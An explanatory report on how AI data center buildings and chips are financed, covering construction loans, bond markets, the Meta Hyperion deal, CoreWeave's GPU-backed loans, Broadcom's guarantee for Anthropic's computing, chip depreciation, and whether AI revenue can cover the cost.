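3. The vehicle takes out a construction loan, usually from a group of banks. Smaller banks can join by buying a share of a loan that a large bank arranges.
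4. When the building opens and the tenant starts paying rent, the vehicle sells bonds or takes out a long-term loan and repays the banks. The banks can then lend the money to another project.

Steps 2 to 4 are a form of project finance. The "prominent role" that Moody's expected banks to play is mainly in step 3.

The bank loan covers only part of the cost. CREFC's *Data Center E-Primer* (2026), a guide from a trade body for commercial real estate lenders, gives typical funding shares. The table applies them to the 200-megawatt campus from Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate, which costs $2.6 billion without computers.

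| Source of money | Share of cost | Amount for a $2.6 billion site |
|---|---|---|
| Senior construction loan | 55–65% | $1.4–1.7 billion |
| Mezzanine debt and preferred equity | 15–25% | $0.4–0.65 billion |
| Developer's own money | The rest | About $0.5 billion at the midpoints |

Senior lenders have first claim on the project's income. Mezzanine lenders and preferred shareholders come next, and they expect returns of 12% to 15% for the extra risk. CREFC reports that senior lenders typically want tenants for about 60% of the space before they lend. A building with a hyperscaler as its only tenant reaches that level as soon as the company signs the lease.

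Some lenders now combine the construction loan and the long-term loan. In *Data center financing* (Hughes, 2026), Advait Arun of the Center for Public Enterprise, a research group, described a deal with a single loan for the life of the data center. The hyperscaler agreed to pay rent even if the power connection was late, and to cover any construction overruns. In November 2025, Arun had warned that data center owners could struggle to refinance if many loans came due at the same time. Six months later, he thought deals like this one had reduced the danger, at least for the largest technology companies.

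### What happens if the tenant leaves?

A hypothetical example, which doesn't come from Moody's or any lender, shows why the length of the lease matters so much. Suppose the owner of the $2.6 billion site borrows 80% of the cost, or $2.08 billion, for 15 years at 6.5% interest. Van Nieuwerburgh puts debt on buildings and power equipment at 70% to 80% of their cost, so 80% is at the high end.

- With equal annual payments, the owner pays the lender about $221 million a year.
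- The site can power 167 megawatts of computers. At $160 per kilowatt per month, the rent is about $320 million a year.
- The rent is 1.45 times the loan payment, which leaves the owner about $99 million a year.

In the first year, $135 million of the payment is interest, so the debt falls slowly at first. The table compares this loan with one on which the owner pays only interest and owes the full amount at the end.

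| Years of rent | Owed with equal payments | Owed with interest-only payments |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $2.08 billion | $2.08 billion |
| 5 | $1.59 billion | $2.08 billion |
| 10 | $0.92 billion | $2.08 billion |
| 15 | Nothing | $2.08 billion |

If the tenant leaves when a five-year lease ends, the owner still owes about $1.6 billion and must pay $18 million a month with no rent coming in. To cover those payments, the owner would have to rent the whole building to a new tenant for at least $110 per kilowatt per month, 31% less than the old rent. The lender could also force a sale, and would recover its money if the building sold for $1.6 billion, about 61% of what it cost.

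This is lease renewal risk. The lender may not lose money, but repayment now depends on rents and property prices that nobody could have known when the loan began. The owner could have saved its $99 million a year into a reserve of nearly $500 million by then, but owners normally pay such profits out to their investors unless the loan forbids it.

A tenant with a 15-year lease owes rent until the debt is repaid. Moody's considers such loans less risky and says the lower risk attracts more investors, including some private credit lenders and infrastructure funds that focus on investment-grade debt.

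A longer lease also supports a larger loan. Payments of $221 million a year would repay a loan of about $1.6 billion over 10 years, $2.1 billion over 15 or $2.4 billion over 20. That helps explain why Moody's expected first leases to keep extending beyond 15 years as projects grew.

#### Would the tenant really leave?

Most tenants have good reason to renew. Rent under an existing lease rises slowly, so Moody's expected renewals in buildings that open between 2025 and 2027 to be cheaper than space in newer buildings. A tenant that left would also have to move thousands of servers or buy new ones for another site.

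However, that argument depends on new buildings continuing to get more expensive. Cleary Gottlieb warned that tenants might prefer newer, cheaper sites with up-to-date designs, particularly if new chips need more power and cooling than an old building can provide. Hyperscalers also own many of their data centers, and Van Nieuwerburgh noted that they could move work out of leased buildings if demand for computing fell. Tenants are therefore most likely to leave when it is hard to find others to replace them.

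A long lease doesn't protect the lender against the tenant's bankruptcy. If the tenant in the example fails after year five, the owner has the same empty building and $1.6 billion of debt, however many years remained on the lease.

### Long-term debt for finished buildings

Once a building has a paying tenant, the owner has three main ways to replace the construction loan.

With an asset-backed security (ABS), the owner repays bondholders from its data centers' income. The bondholders usually have a claim on the leases, the properties and the company that operates them. In many deals, the owner can later add data centers and sell more bonds against them.

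A commercial mortgage-backed security (CMBS) is a bond repaid from mortgage payments on a fixed set of buildings. Most data center CMBS are "single-asset, single-borrower" deals, backed by one large mortgage rather than a pool of small ones.

Private credit is a loan that an owner negotiates directly with investment funds or insurers. The lender can tailor the terms to the project, and neither side has to sell the debt to the public.

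| | ABS | CMBS | Private credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main buyers or lenders | Funds and insurers that specialize in asset-backed bonds | Investors in commercial property bonds | Credit funds, insurers, pension funds |
| Basis for the size of the loan | Contracted income | Usually 65–70% of the property's value | Negotiated |
| Can the owner add buildings? | Often | No | Depends on the contract |

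The ABS and CMBS entries come mainly from CREFC. Its examples show that bonds of the same type can carry very different risks. In January 2026, the operator DataBank sold a $665 million ABS backed by 36 data centers with about 1,750 tenants. A few months earlier, QTS, a developer owned by Blackstone, sold an ABS of about $600 million backed by one single-tenant building in Phoenix. Losing one tenant would barely affect DataBank's bondholders, but the holders of the Phoenix bond could lose all of their income.

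#### Short bonds on long leases

Many of these bonds come due in about five years, well before the lease ends. KBRA (2026) rated one backed by a $1.05 billion mortgage on two data centers in Allen, Texas, with a combined capacity of 76.5 megawatts. The borrower pays only interest for five years, then owes the full amount, or $13.7 million per megawatt. The owner in the worked example would have paid its debt down to about $9.5 million per megawatt of computing load by that point.

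Refinancing can therefore bring back a risk that a fully repaid construction loan would have avoided. An owner should be able to find a new lender if the tenant has ten years left on its lease, but if only two years are left, the lender will want to know whether the tenant plans to stay.

The way lenders value property adds to the problem, because a loan that looks cautious next to the appraisal can be larger than the cost of construction. An appraiser often values a leased building by dividing its annual income by the return that buyers expect. At a hypothetical return of 7%, $320 million of rent makes the example site worth about $4.6 billion, although it cost $2.6 billion to build. A loan of 65% of the appraised value would be about $3 billion, enough for the owner to repay the construction loan, recover all of its own money and have cash left over. But most of the extra value comes from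 the lease, and the building would lose it if the tenant left.

Bond investors also find data centers hard to assess. An investor told 金融界 that tenants often insist on keeping their names and lease terms confidential. Alex Killick of CWCapital, which manages troubled property loans, said his firm re-evaluates offices and hotels every day but didn't know how to do the same for a data center two years after a deal. CWCapital is building a stress test to help it do so.

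If a borrower defaults, the bondholders' representative may have to run the data center until it can sell it. Losing power for even a few minutes could drive away the tenant, a bigger loss than the month's rent an office would lose by closing for a month. Rawle Howard of Mount Street, a firm that represents bondholders, said in Bisnow's *Data Center Transparency, Operating Concerns Raise Alarms In Ballooning CMBS Market* that ordinary property managers couldn't do the job: "You need engineers who understand power, cooling, all the equipment." Mount Street has begun to build a specialist team.

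### How much are lenders providing?

Bonds backed by data centers are a small part of data center lending. S&P Global (2026) estimated that lenders committed $122 billion of credit to data center properties in 2025. US issuers sold about $26 billion of these bonds (ABS and CMBS) that year, about a fifth as much. The comparison is rough because the two figures may overlap.

In Chicago Booth's *How Worried Should We Be About AI Debt?*, the finance lecturer Stefan Hepp put outstanding debt at about $250 billion in project and data center finance, $200 billion in private credit, and $60 billion in infrastructure and asset-backed securities. The private credit figure is an estimate because funds often don't publish their loans.

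Morgan Stanley expects private credit to supply most of the debt for data centers. According to Van Nieuwerburgh, the bank forecast that hyperscalers' computing needs would require $2.9 trillion of investment from 2025 through 2028. About 40% would be debt: $800 billion of private credit, $200 billion of corporate debt and $150 billion of structured finance such as ABS and CMBS. The breakdown doesn't list banks separately, perhaps because long-term lenders eventually replace most of the banks' construction loans.

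Banks still affect the quality of the debt that other investors eventually hold. A bank that expects to sell a loan within two or three years has less reason to worry about what happens in year ten. Van Nieuwerburgh cites early research by Pedro Gete and Amparo Mercader, who argue that lenders are starting to make data center mortgages in order to sell them. The same practice weakened standards for home loans before 2008. Data center lenders, however, have far fewer loans to examine, and many of the tenants are among the world's strongest companies.

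#### Did the bond market grow in 2026?

In January, Moody's expected both ABS and CMBS sales to reach records in 2026, with ABS growing considerably. Sales so far suggest slower growth, or possibly none.

| Year | US data center ABS | US data center CMBS |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $6.2 billion | $3.2 billion |
| 2022 | $1.0 billion | $0.3 billion |
| 2023 | $5.9 billion | $2.7 billion |
| 2024 | $8.4 billion | $3.0 billion |
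| 2025 | About $15 billion | About $11 billion |
| 2026, partial | More than $10 billion by about August | About $6 billion by mid-September |

The annual figures come from CREFC, which counts only the CMBS deals that have a single borrower or very large loans.

Data center owners had sold about $6.3 billion of asset-backed securities (ABS) in 2026 by around June, according to GlobalCapital's *Rapid QTS data center deal both a warning and a sign*. GlobalCapital's *Data center ABS may not be easy as first thought* put sales above $10 billion by late summer. At the average pace of the first eight months, the 2026 total would be about $15 billion, the same as in 2025. At the faster summer pace, it would be around $17 billion.

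The CMBS figure comes from 金融界, which reported about $17 billion of data center CMBS sales since the start of 2025. Subtracting $11 billion for 2025 leaves $6 billion for 2026 so far. Trepp's *Office Deals Led CMBS Growth Through July 2026, & Data Centers Arrived* put all US CMBS sales at $76.2 billion through July, and CRE Daily's *CMBS Issuance Hits $76B as Office, Data Centers Dominate* put the data center share at 7.5%. Together they give nearly the same result, $5.7 billion in seven months, or just under $10 billion over a full year at that pace.

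A few large deals could still push CMBS sales past the 2025 record. A single QTS deal in November 2025 raised $3.5 billion. Citigroup expects sales to rise by about 50% to $18–20 billion in 2027, which implies $12–13 billion in 2026. In November the investment firm Blue Owl was preparing a $513 million CMBS deal to buy a new data center in northern Virginia that Amazon leases (Coen, 2026, *Blue Owl Preps $513M CMBS Data Center Deal*).

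The more ambitious forecasts of 2026 issuance look too high. Deutsche Bank predicted $25 billion of ABS and $15 billion of CMBS, and analysts cited in GlobalCapital's *US data center CMBS issuance could double in 2026* (2025) expected nearly $20 billion of CMBS. At the recent pace, combined issuance would be roughly $25–30 billion, compared with $26 billion in 2025. By contrast, Moody's forecast in November that the six hyperscalers would have $800 billion of capital spending in 2026, double the roughly $400 billion they spent in 2025.

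This is partly because owners sell these bonds mainly when a building is finished, so the construction boom of 2025 and 2026 will reach the bond market later. KBRA (2026) expected bond sales to rise as owners complete the next wave of data centers.

Investors have also begun to demand more interest. Barclays figures reported by 金融界 showed that the safest, AAA-rated classes of data center CMBS paid an average of 1.65 percentage points above their benchmark interest rate, compared with 0.93 points for offices, which have struggled since the pandemic. On $1 billion of debt, the difference costs a data center owner about $7 million a year. In September, the sellers of a $356 million bond for a 30-megawatt site in Illinois had to offer more interest than they had first proposed, the third such case in a few months.

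Moody's warned that many institutions limit how much they can lend against one type of property or one tenant. Those limits matter because a few companies rent most of the space. According to CREFC, Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Oracle accounted for 73% of the capacity leased in the first ten months of 2025. An insurer might buy bonds from five developers and find that all five bonds depend on rent from Amazon.

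Some borrowers pay lenders more than others. GlobalCapital reported that recent five-year asset-backed securities from the developers CloudHQ and Compass paid about 1.2 percentage points above the benchmark, while one from Flexential in April paid 2.45 points above it. Coen (2026) reported in *With Data Centers, Lenders Are Getting a Lot More Selective* that lenders in general were becoming more selective by October, partly because of local opposition to new sites.

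### Meta's Hyperion deal

Hyperion, Meta's campus in Louisiana, has about 2 gigawatts of planned capacity and costs around $30 billion. One bond sale raised most of the money before the campus was finished, replacing the usual bank loan and later refinancing.

Meta sold 80% of the project to Blue Owl for about $2.5 billion and kept the other 20%. At that price, all the equity was worth about $3.1 billion. In October 2025 the special-purpose vehicle, Beignet, borrowed $27.3 billion. Debt therefore covers about 90% of the cost, well above the 70% to 80% that Van Nieuwerburgh describes as usual for such assets.

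Lenders would normally want a 20-year lease for a bond that runs until 2049. Meta instead agreed to a series of five leases of four years each, starting in 2029, and can leave at the end of any of them. If the owners repaid the bond in equal installments over those 20 years, they would still owe about $24 billion when the first lease ended in 2033. (The actual repayment schedule may differ.)

Meta's residual value guarantee is meant to protect the bondholders against that risk. Suppose Meta left in 2033, when the guaranteed minimum was $24 billion, and the owners sold the campus for $15 billion. Meta would owe $9 billion, and the sale and the payment together would clear the debt. According to Arun in Hughes, Meta also agreed to cover construction overruns.

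The bondholders therefore depend on Meta whether it stays in the data center or leaves. S&P rated the bond A+, one step below its rating for Meta itself. That rating is reasonable if Meta can pay, but Meta would owe the most under the guarantee if demand for AI computing collapsed, and it might also be short of cash then.

Investors accepted the arrangement eagerly. The bond manager PIMCO was the largest buyer, and by February the bond was trading at 107% of its face value. Arun said investors were treating it almost like government debt. Selling the debt as a corporate bond probably helped, because many funds can buy corporate bonds but not project loans.

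#### Why did Meta choose a more expensive loan?

The bond paid 6.58% when it was issued. Van Nieuwerburgh estimated that this was at least 1 percentage point more than Meta would probably have paid to borrow directly, and in a later talk put the difference at 1.2 points. One point on $27.3 billion is $273 million a year at first, and the extra interest totals more than $5 billion over the life of the bond. Meta pays this extra interest through its rent.

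In return, Meta keeps the debt off its balance sheet. Van Nieuwerburgh argues this protects Meta's share price, because investors pay more for a fast-growing software company than for an owner of expensive infrastructure. He thinks the benefit far outweighs the interest. He can be right only if shareholders give more weight to Meta's reported debt than to the promises it doesn't report as debt, which is hard to prove.

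The right to leave is itself valuable to Meta. If other companies still want the campus in 2033, it may sell for more than the guaranteed minimum, and Meta could leave without paying anything, whereas a 20-year lease would have committed it to 16 more years of rent. But if nobody wants the campus, leaving could cost Meta billions, so Meta has much less freedom to leave when it would most want to.

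Other companies may copy parts of the deal, but few have the credit to copy all of it. A similar guarantee from a weaker tenant would be worth much less to a lender. CREFC noted that protections like Meta's vary from deal to deal and are not yet standard.

### Sites for OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic use a lot of data center space, but neither had a public credit rating when Van Nieuwerburgh wrote in March 2026, so a lender would hesitate to make a 15-year loan that depended on either company's rent. Developers usually solve this by bringing in a larger company, in one of two ways.

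The larger company can sign the lease itself. Oracle, for example, rents a building from a developer and sells the computing power to OpenAI. If OpenAI stops paying, Oracle still owes the rent, so the lender relies on Oracle's credit. Moody's said long-term leases with Microsoft and, increasingly, Oracle supported most of the financing for OpenAI's sites.

Alternatively, a smaller company signs the lease and a larger one guarantees it. The smaller company is often a neocloud, which mainly rents out GPU computing. Cleary Gottlieb describes guarantees from a tenant's parent company and credit "wrappers" from hyperscalers. With a wrapper, the hyperscaler agrees to pay some or all of the rent if the neocloud can't. Without either, the lender has to judge whether it could find another tenant.

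The lender's protection depends on the credit of the company that signs the lease. Two identical buildings might both serve OpenAI, with Microsoft leasing one and Oracle leasing the other. Oracle has much weaker credit than Microsoft and depends heavily on OpenAI for future revenue, so a failure at OpenAI would also weaken Oracle, which is supposed to protect the lender from that failure. Moody's acknowledged in January that OpenAI's growing presence was a rising credit risk even where a stronger company had signed the lease.

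The protection a guarantee gives a lender also depends on its terms. In the worked example, a guarantee that expired after ten years would leave $0.9 billion of debt without support from the larger company. Cleary Gottlieb warned that construction delays can give a tenant the right to cancel its lease and may put the hyperscaler's guarantee at risk. The lender could then have an unfinished building and nobody to pay for it.

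### Former bitcoin miners

Bitcoin miners, which run large numbers of computers to earn cryptocurrency, can use their existing grid connections to open AI data centers sooner, but their credit is much weaker than a hyperscaler's. In January Moody's rated WULF Compute, a subsidiary of the miner TeraWulf, at Ba2, two steps below investment grade. It rated Cipher Compute, which belongs to Cipher Mining, and Flash Compute, a joint venture between TeraWulf and the neocloud Fluidstack, one step lower at Ba3.

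The miners have turned to secured bonds, which give investors a claim on the data center and its leases. Cleary Gottlieb describes these as a mix of project finance and high-yield bonds, which are rated below investment grade. Buyers want more interest for the risk. If the site in the worked example borrowed at a hypothetical 9% instead of 6.5%, its payments would rise from $221 million to $258 million a year. The rent would then be only 1.24 times the payments, leaving less room for a late opening or a missed payment.

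Moody's expected more deals like these, with terms that protect lenders. But it warned that many of the miners' sites are in less important markets, where cheap power may not be enough to keep tenants in the long run. These sites suit training AI models, which can happen far from users, though they may be less useful for answering users' requests until technology reduces delays over long distances. Lenders to these sites therefore have more reason than most to want to be repaid before the first lease ends.

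## How are the chips paid for?

Hyperscalers buy most of their chips with their own cash and corporate bonds, so their lenders rely on the whole company's credit. Smaller cloud companies and AI developers have weaker credit, and many of them borrow against the chips and their customers' contracts to use them. Stefan Hepp estimated in an article for Chicago Booth that specialist computing companies have borrowed about $35 billion against GPUs and other assets. In June 2026, a single deal to buy chips for Anthropic raised about the same amount. Even if the two sums don't overlap, together they equal less than a tenth of the $800 billion that Moody's expects the six hyperscalers to spend in 2026.

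### Why chips are harder to lend against

Computing equipment makes up about two-thirds of the cost of an AI campus, and a tenant may replace it several times during the life of the building. On the four-year cycle that Moody's described for the most advanced uses, the tenant of Van Nieuwerburgh's 200-megawatt campus would buy five sets of equipment in 20 years. At $5.6 billion each, they would cost $28 billion, almost 13 times as much as the $2.2 billion building. (This calculation is not from Moody's.)

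A lender that takes over an empty building can wait for a new tenant, but one that takes over chips has to rent them out or sell them quickly because Nvidia brings out a new design every year. Hepp wrote that nobody yet knows what a used GPU is worth. If several AI companies stopped paying at once, their lenders would all be selling chips, which would push prices down further. One advantage of chips is that a lender can move them to another site, if it can find one with enough power and cooling.

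### How a GPU-backed loan works

CoreWeave had $21.6 billion of total debt at the end of 2025, including $9.7 billion of loans secured by chips and customer contracts, according to its *2025 Annual Report*.

1. CoreWeave signs a contract with a customer, who commits to paying for computing for several years.
2. A CoreWeave subsidiary holds the chips and receives the customer's payments. The lenders get first claim on the subsidiary's shares and on nearly everything it owns.
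3. The subsidiary draws the loan in stages as it buys equipment. The loan covers only part of the purchase price, and the limit depends on the cost of the GPU servers.
4. The subsidiary uses the customer's payments to repay the loan in monthly or quarterly installments, usually over about five years. It has to keep some cash in reserve, and CoreWeave can take what is left over.
5. If the subsidiary defaults, the lenders can take the chips. CoreWeave also guaranteed all the loans it had taken out by the end of 2025, so those lenders can claim against the parent company too.

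A customer's contract with CoreWeave protects lenders less than a building lease would, because CoreWeave sells a service and may owe customers credits if the computers aren't available. Lenders therefore depend on CoreWeave to keep the chips running, even when the customer has excellent credit.

The interest rate has varied widely. The table gives effective rates, which include fees, for the loans made before 2026. SOFR is a benchmark interest rate for overnight dollar loans.

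| Date of loan | Maximum size | Interest | Final repayment |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | $2.3 billion | 15% | March 2028 |
| May 2024 | $7.6 billion | 10% | Five years after each draw |
| July 2025 | $2.6 billion | 9% | August 2030 |
| September 2025 | $3.0 billion | 9% | Five years after each draw |
| March 2026 | $8.5 billion | SOFR plus 2.25 points, or about 5.9% fixed | March 2032 |
| Later in 2026 | $3.1 billion | SOFR plus 4.50 points | After about 5.5 years |

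CoreWeave announced that the March 2026 loan was the first of its kind to get an investment-grade rating. Moody's rated it A3, six steps above the rating it gave CoreWeave in January and three below Meta's. The loan's rating is higher than CoreWeave's because of Meta's contracts, which back the loan and are worth at least $19 billion, according to Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Raises $8.5 Billion GPU Loan Backed by Meta Deal* (2026). The loan is also "non-recourse", so the lenders can't claim against CoreWeave's other assets.

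CoreWeave said the next loan paid for equipment to serve two large customers with credit ratings below investment grade. Its margin over SOFR was twice that of the previous loan, and the extra 2.25 percentage points on $3.1 billion cost about $70 million a year at first. The two loans differ in other ways, but the gap suggests that lenders care more about who is renting the chips than about the chips.

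#### A loan that outlasts its contracts

In August 2026 CoreWeave arranged another loan, of $2.6 billion, on riskier terms. The loan runs about five years, but the customer contracts backing it average only about three, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises CoreWeave on $2.6 Billion Loan Facility* (2026). On earlier loans, the contracts lasted until the debt was due. The law firm, which advised CoreWeave, attributed the change to lenders' confidence in long-term demand for GPUs.

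This time CoreWeave guaranteed the debt. The borrower must also earn at least 1.35 times its debt payments, according to The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Closes $2.6 Billion AI Loan at Wider Spread* (2026). Moody's rated the loan Ba2, two steps below investment grade. For roughly the last two years of the loan, the lenders will depend on CoreWeave finding new customers for used chips.

### When is the debt larger than the value of the chips?

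A hypothetical example shows how much depends on the life of the chips. Suppose a company buys $1 billion of chips and borrows $800 million of the price for five years at 9%. Equal annual payments come to about $206 million. The table compares the debt with the value of the chips if they lose the same amount of value each year, over either four years or six. (The figures are not from Moody's or any lender.)

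| End of year | Debt | Chips that last four years | Chips that last six years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $800 million | $1,000 million | $1,000 million |
| 1 | $666 million | $750 million | $833 million |
| 2 | $521 million | $500 million | $667 million |
| 3 | $362 million | $250 million | $500 million |
| 4 | $189 million | Nothing | $333 million |
| 5 | Nothing | Nothing | $167 million |

The chips are always worth more than the debt if they last six years, but if they last only four, the debt exceeds their value by the end of the second year. A lender that had to sell them a year later would lose $112 million, or almost a third of what it was owed.

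Resale prices may also fall fastest at first, as they do for cars. If the chips lost 35% of their remaining value each year, they would be worth $650 million after one year, already less than the debt.

The lender loses nothing from the shortfall as long as the customer keeps paying. But if the contract ended after three years, the owner would still owe $362 million, or 45% of the original loan. For CoreWeave's August loan, 45% is about $1.2 billion.

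The owner would then need new customers to cover payments of $206 million a year. If it had been earning 1.35 times that amount after running costs, those earnings could fall by 26% and still cover the payments. Rental prices could not fall as far, because the owner would still have to pay for power and space. If running costs had taken 30% of revenue, an 18% drop in rental prices would leave only enough to make the payments.

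### How long do chips stay useful?

Companies and their critics disagree about this partly because a chip can keep working long after it stops being good enough for the most advanced models. An owner can move it from training to less demanding work, such as answering users' requests. A company can therefore replace its training servers every four years and still use the old ones for six years in total. A lender's main concern is how much the chips earn in their later years.

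#### The accounting dispute

The longer a company expects to use its chips, the less depreciation it records each year and the higher its reported profit. Advait Arun told Hughes that hyperscalers had moved to depreciation schedules of about five or six years, which smooths their earnings. He said nobody had confirmed how long GPUs last and that it could be as little as about three years.

The effect on profits could be large. If 60% of the six hyperscalers' $800 billion goes on servers, as it does at Alphabet, they will buy $480 billion of them in 2026. Spreading that over six years costs $80 billion a year, compared with $120 billion over four. Reported profits before tax would be $40 billion a year higher for the first four years, then $80 billion a year lower for the next two. (This is an illustration, not a forecast.)

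The choice of depreciation schedule doesn't change how much cash a company has or what its chips would sell for. A six-year schedule overstates profits only if the company has to replace the chips sooner, in which case it would also need the cash for new ones sooner.

CoreWeave seems to assume in its accounts that its chips will have a fairly long life. It recorded $2.4 billion of depreciation in 2025 on equipment and software whose original cost averaged about $17 billion that year, which implies a life of about seven years. The figure for chips is probably lower, because the total includes longer-lasting building equipment and some of the chips may have arrived late in the year. But CoreWeave's lenders generally want their money back within about five years.

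CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, said in his letter to shareholders that older generations of chips would keep running alongside new ones. CoreWeave has an interest in that being true, but Moody's partly agrees, saying that experienced GPU rental companies with large technology customers are increasingly able to use chips beyond their first life cycle.

#### Rental prices in 2026

Rental prices are better evidence of the chips' useful life than either side's assumptions, and in 2026 they were mostly consistent with a longer one. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) tracked 75 providers' list prices for on-demand GPU rental. The table shows the median hourly price.

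| Chips launched | October 2024 | November 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 or later | $2.12 | $5.45 | +157% |
| 2020–2023 | $1.35 | $1.60 | +19% |
| Before 2020 | $1.77 | $1.06 | −40% |

The middle group includes Nvidia's A100, from 2020, and its successor, the H100. Their rents have risen over two years, when they should have fallen if the chips were losing value as fast as the critics fear. In early November an A100 rented for an average of $1.49 an hour on Akash Network's computing marketplace (2026), and an H100 for about 83% more.

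The index is a rough guide because the chips and providers on offer change from month to month. In October 2024 the oldest group was more expensive than the middle one, probably because of the mix of listings. The newest group has also changed, as it includes Nvidia's B200, which came to market only in September 2025, according to the investor Tunguz (2026).

How long rents stay high depends partly on why they are high. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* points to lasting demand, since H100s can still be the best value for some training work. But Akash Network said H100 rents rose in early 2026 because available capacity had effectively sold out, not because the hardware had become more valuable. If so, rents could fall when chip makers catch up with demand, which could happen before some of the loans made in 2026 end in 2031 or 2032.

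The gap in rent between the B200 and the older H200 shrank to $0.28 an hour in November 2025, then widened to $1.80 in 2026. Tunguz read this as a warning that older chips lose value when new models need new chip designs. The H200 did lose value relative to the B200, but the gap can also widen because the B200's rent rises, which doesn't harm a lender whose loan depends on the H200.

New chips usually do more computing with the same power, so a shortage of electricity could eventually lead owners that can't get a bigger grid connection to retire older chips that still work. So far, the shortage of new chips seems to have mattered more.

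### How chip suppliers support the loans

A chip supplier can make a lender more willing to finance its customers by promising to rent unused chips or to cover a loss on their resale. The supplier sells more chips, but it also takes on some of the risk that they become obsolete.

Suppliers can also arrange credit more directly. At the end of 2025 CoreWeave owed $3.8 billion under financing agreements with equipment makers, mostly for terms of one to three years.

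#### Nvidia and CoreWeave

In September 2025 CoreWeave disclosed that Nvidia, one of its shareholders, had agreed to buy $6.3 billion of cloud services. Through 2032, Nvidia must buy any capacity that CoreWeave's customers don't use, according to Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Says Nvidia Cloud Contract Valued at $6.3 Billion* (2025).

Hepp described this as Nvidia supporting the resale value of its own hardware. Nvidia promised to rent computing, not to cover CoreWeave's losses if it resells the chips. The effect on a lender is similar, because the chips can keep earning money after a customer leaves.

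The agreement is small for a company of CoreWeave's size. Its $6.3 billion, spread evenly, is about $1 billion a year. CoreWeave's customers had signed contracts for $66.8 billion of future revenue by the end of 2025, so Nvidia could replace less than a tenth of that revenue.

#### Broadcom and Anthropic

In June 2026, Broadcom, which works with Google on its TPU chips, announced a $35 billion deal with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone to supply Anthropic with more than a gigawatt of computing (Broadcom, 2026). Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how the deal works.

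A special-purpose vehicle borrows up to $34.5 billion, buys racks of TPUs and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's payments cover the interest and repay the debt. Investors release the money in about 16 stages as the racks arrive, so the debt doesn't run far ahead of the collateral. (Separate loans pay for the buildings, with some support from Google.)

| Class of debt | Amount | Interest | Does Broadcom cover losses? |
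|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 point above US government bonds | Yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No |

If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or have the racks sold. The proceeds go to the A1 and A2 investors first, and Broadcom makes up any shortfall. Suppose the vehicle owed them $25 billion, owed the B investors $4 billion, and sold the racks for $12 billion. Broadcom would pay $13 billion and the B investors would get nothing. If the racks sold for $27 billion, Broadcom would pay nothing and the B investors would recover half their money. (The amounts are hypothetical.)

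Broadcom (2026) put its maximum exposure at $29 billion in a quarterly filing that doesn't name the customer. Quartz (2026) reported that Broadcom must cover the full balance owed to the A1 and A2 investors, who are lending $30 billion. Both figures can be right because Anthropic will start repaying the early stages of the loan before the last racks arrive.

The B investors charge 2.75 percentage points more than the A2 investors. Because the A2 investors also get paid first, Epoch AI treats the difference as an upper limit on the value of Broadcom's guarantee. On $24 billion, that limit is $660 million a year.

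### Is Broadcom's guarantee strong enough?

Broadcom would probably have to pay out on the guarantee when a collapse in demand for AI chips was also hurting its own sales. Hepp compared it to the bond insurers that backed risky debt before the 2008 financial crisis and couldn't pay when the debt failed. Campbell and Pau, journalists at the technology news site The Information, called the guarantee a bigger gamble for Broadcom than similar deals are for Nvidia, which has more money.

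Broadcom can very likely afford this one deal. Its operations brought in $10.5 billion of cash in the three months to early May 2026, so $29 billion is less than nine months of cash at that rate. Unlike the bond insurers, it also has a large second business, software, which earned $5.6 billion of operating income in the same quarter before some shared costs.

Broadcom and its partners want to support more than 20 gigawatts of computing through 2028. If Broadcom repeated the deal at that scale, guaranteeing $29 billion for each gigawatt, its exposure would reach $580 billion. It hasn't said it will do that, and repayments on early deals would reduce the total. By May 2026, it had also committed to buying $128 billion of goods and services, nearly all of it in the next two financial years. In a slump, Broadcom could owe money to its suppliers and to Anthropic's lenders at the same time.

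### Who carries the risk of obsolescence?

While a contract lasts, the customer carries most of the risk. Anthropic has to keep paying for its TPUs for five years even if much better chips appear after two. When a contract ends, the risk passes to the owner of the chips. Hyperscalers own most of their chips, so their shareholders bear any losses first.

Lenders lose money only if the customer defaults or the contract ends before the loan is repaid, and the chips are then worth less than the remaining debt. In the Anthropic deal, the vehicle's owners and the B investors would lose money before Broadcom did. The A1 and A2 investors would lose money only if Broadcom couldn't pay.

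The lenders behind CoreWeave's August loan have less protection. The contracts backing the loan end before it is repaid, and after that the lenders have only the chips and a guarantee from CoreWeave, which Moody's rated three steps below investment grade in January. CoreWeave had $6.7 billion of debt to repay in 2026, more than twice the cash its operations brought in during 2025. If rents for older chips fell sharply, CoreWeave would earn less on many of its chips at the same time as these lenders needed its guarantee.

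## Will AI revenue cover the cost?

AI revenue could plausibly cover a $3 trillion buildout by about 2030. But companies are on course to spend much more than that, and revenue growing at its current pace wouldn't cover the spending in the largest forecasts. Moody's didn't say how much revenue the investment would need, so the calculations below are illustrative and not part of its forecast.

### What $3 trillion has to earn

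The owner of a data center has to recover the cost of the equipment before it becomes obsolete, and earn a return. Suppose an AI campus costs $41 billion per gigawatt, as Van Nieuwerburgh estimates, and investors want a return of 10% a year.

1. The computing equipment costs $28 billion. Recovering that over five years takes $7.4 billion a year.
2. The building and power connections cost $13 billion. Recovering that over 20 years takes $1.5 billion a year.
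3. Each gigawatt therefore has to earn $8.9 billion a year.
4. At $41 billion per gigawatt, $3 trillion buys about 73 gigawatts, which have to earn about $650 billion a year.

Each dollar of investment has to bring in about 22 cents a year. Electricity adds fairly little. At a hypothetical price of $70 per megawatt-hour, running 73 gigawatts of capacity at 70% of full power would cost about $31 billion a year. Salaries and research cost more than electricity, especially at the AI companies.

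The result depends heavily on how long the chips last. The last column shows the result as a price per GPU-hour, using Van Nieuwerburgh's figure of 1,170 racks of 72 GPUs per 200 megawatts and assuming that customers rent each GPU 70% of the time.

| Life of the chips | Needed per gigawatt, per year | Needed for $3 trillion, per year | Needed per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four years | $10.4 billion | $760 billion | $4.01 |
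| Five years | $8.9 billion | $650 billion | $3.45 |
| Six years | $8.0 billion | $580 billion | $3.08 |

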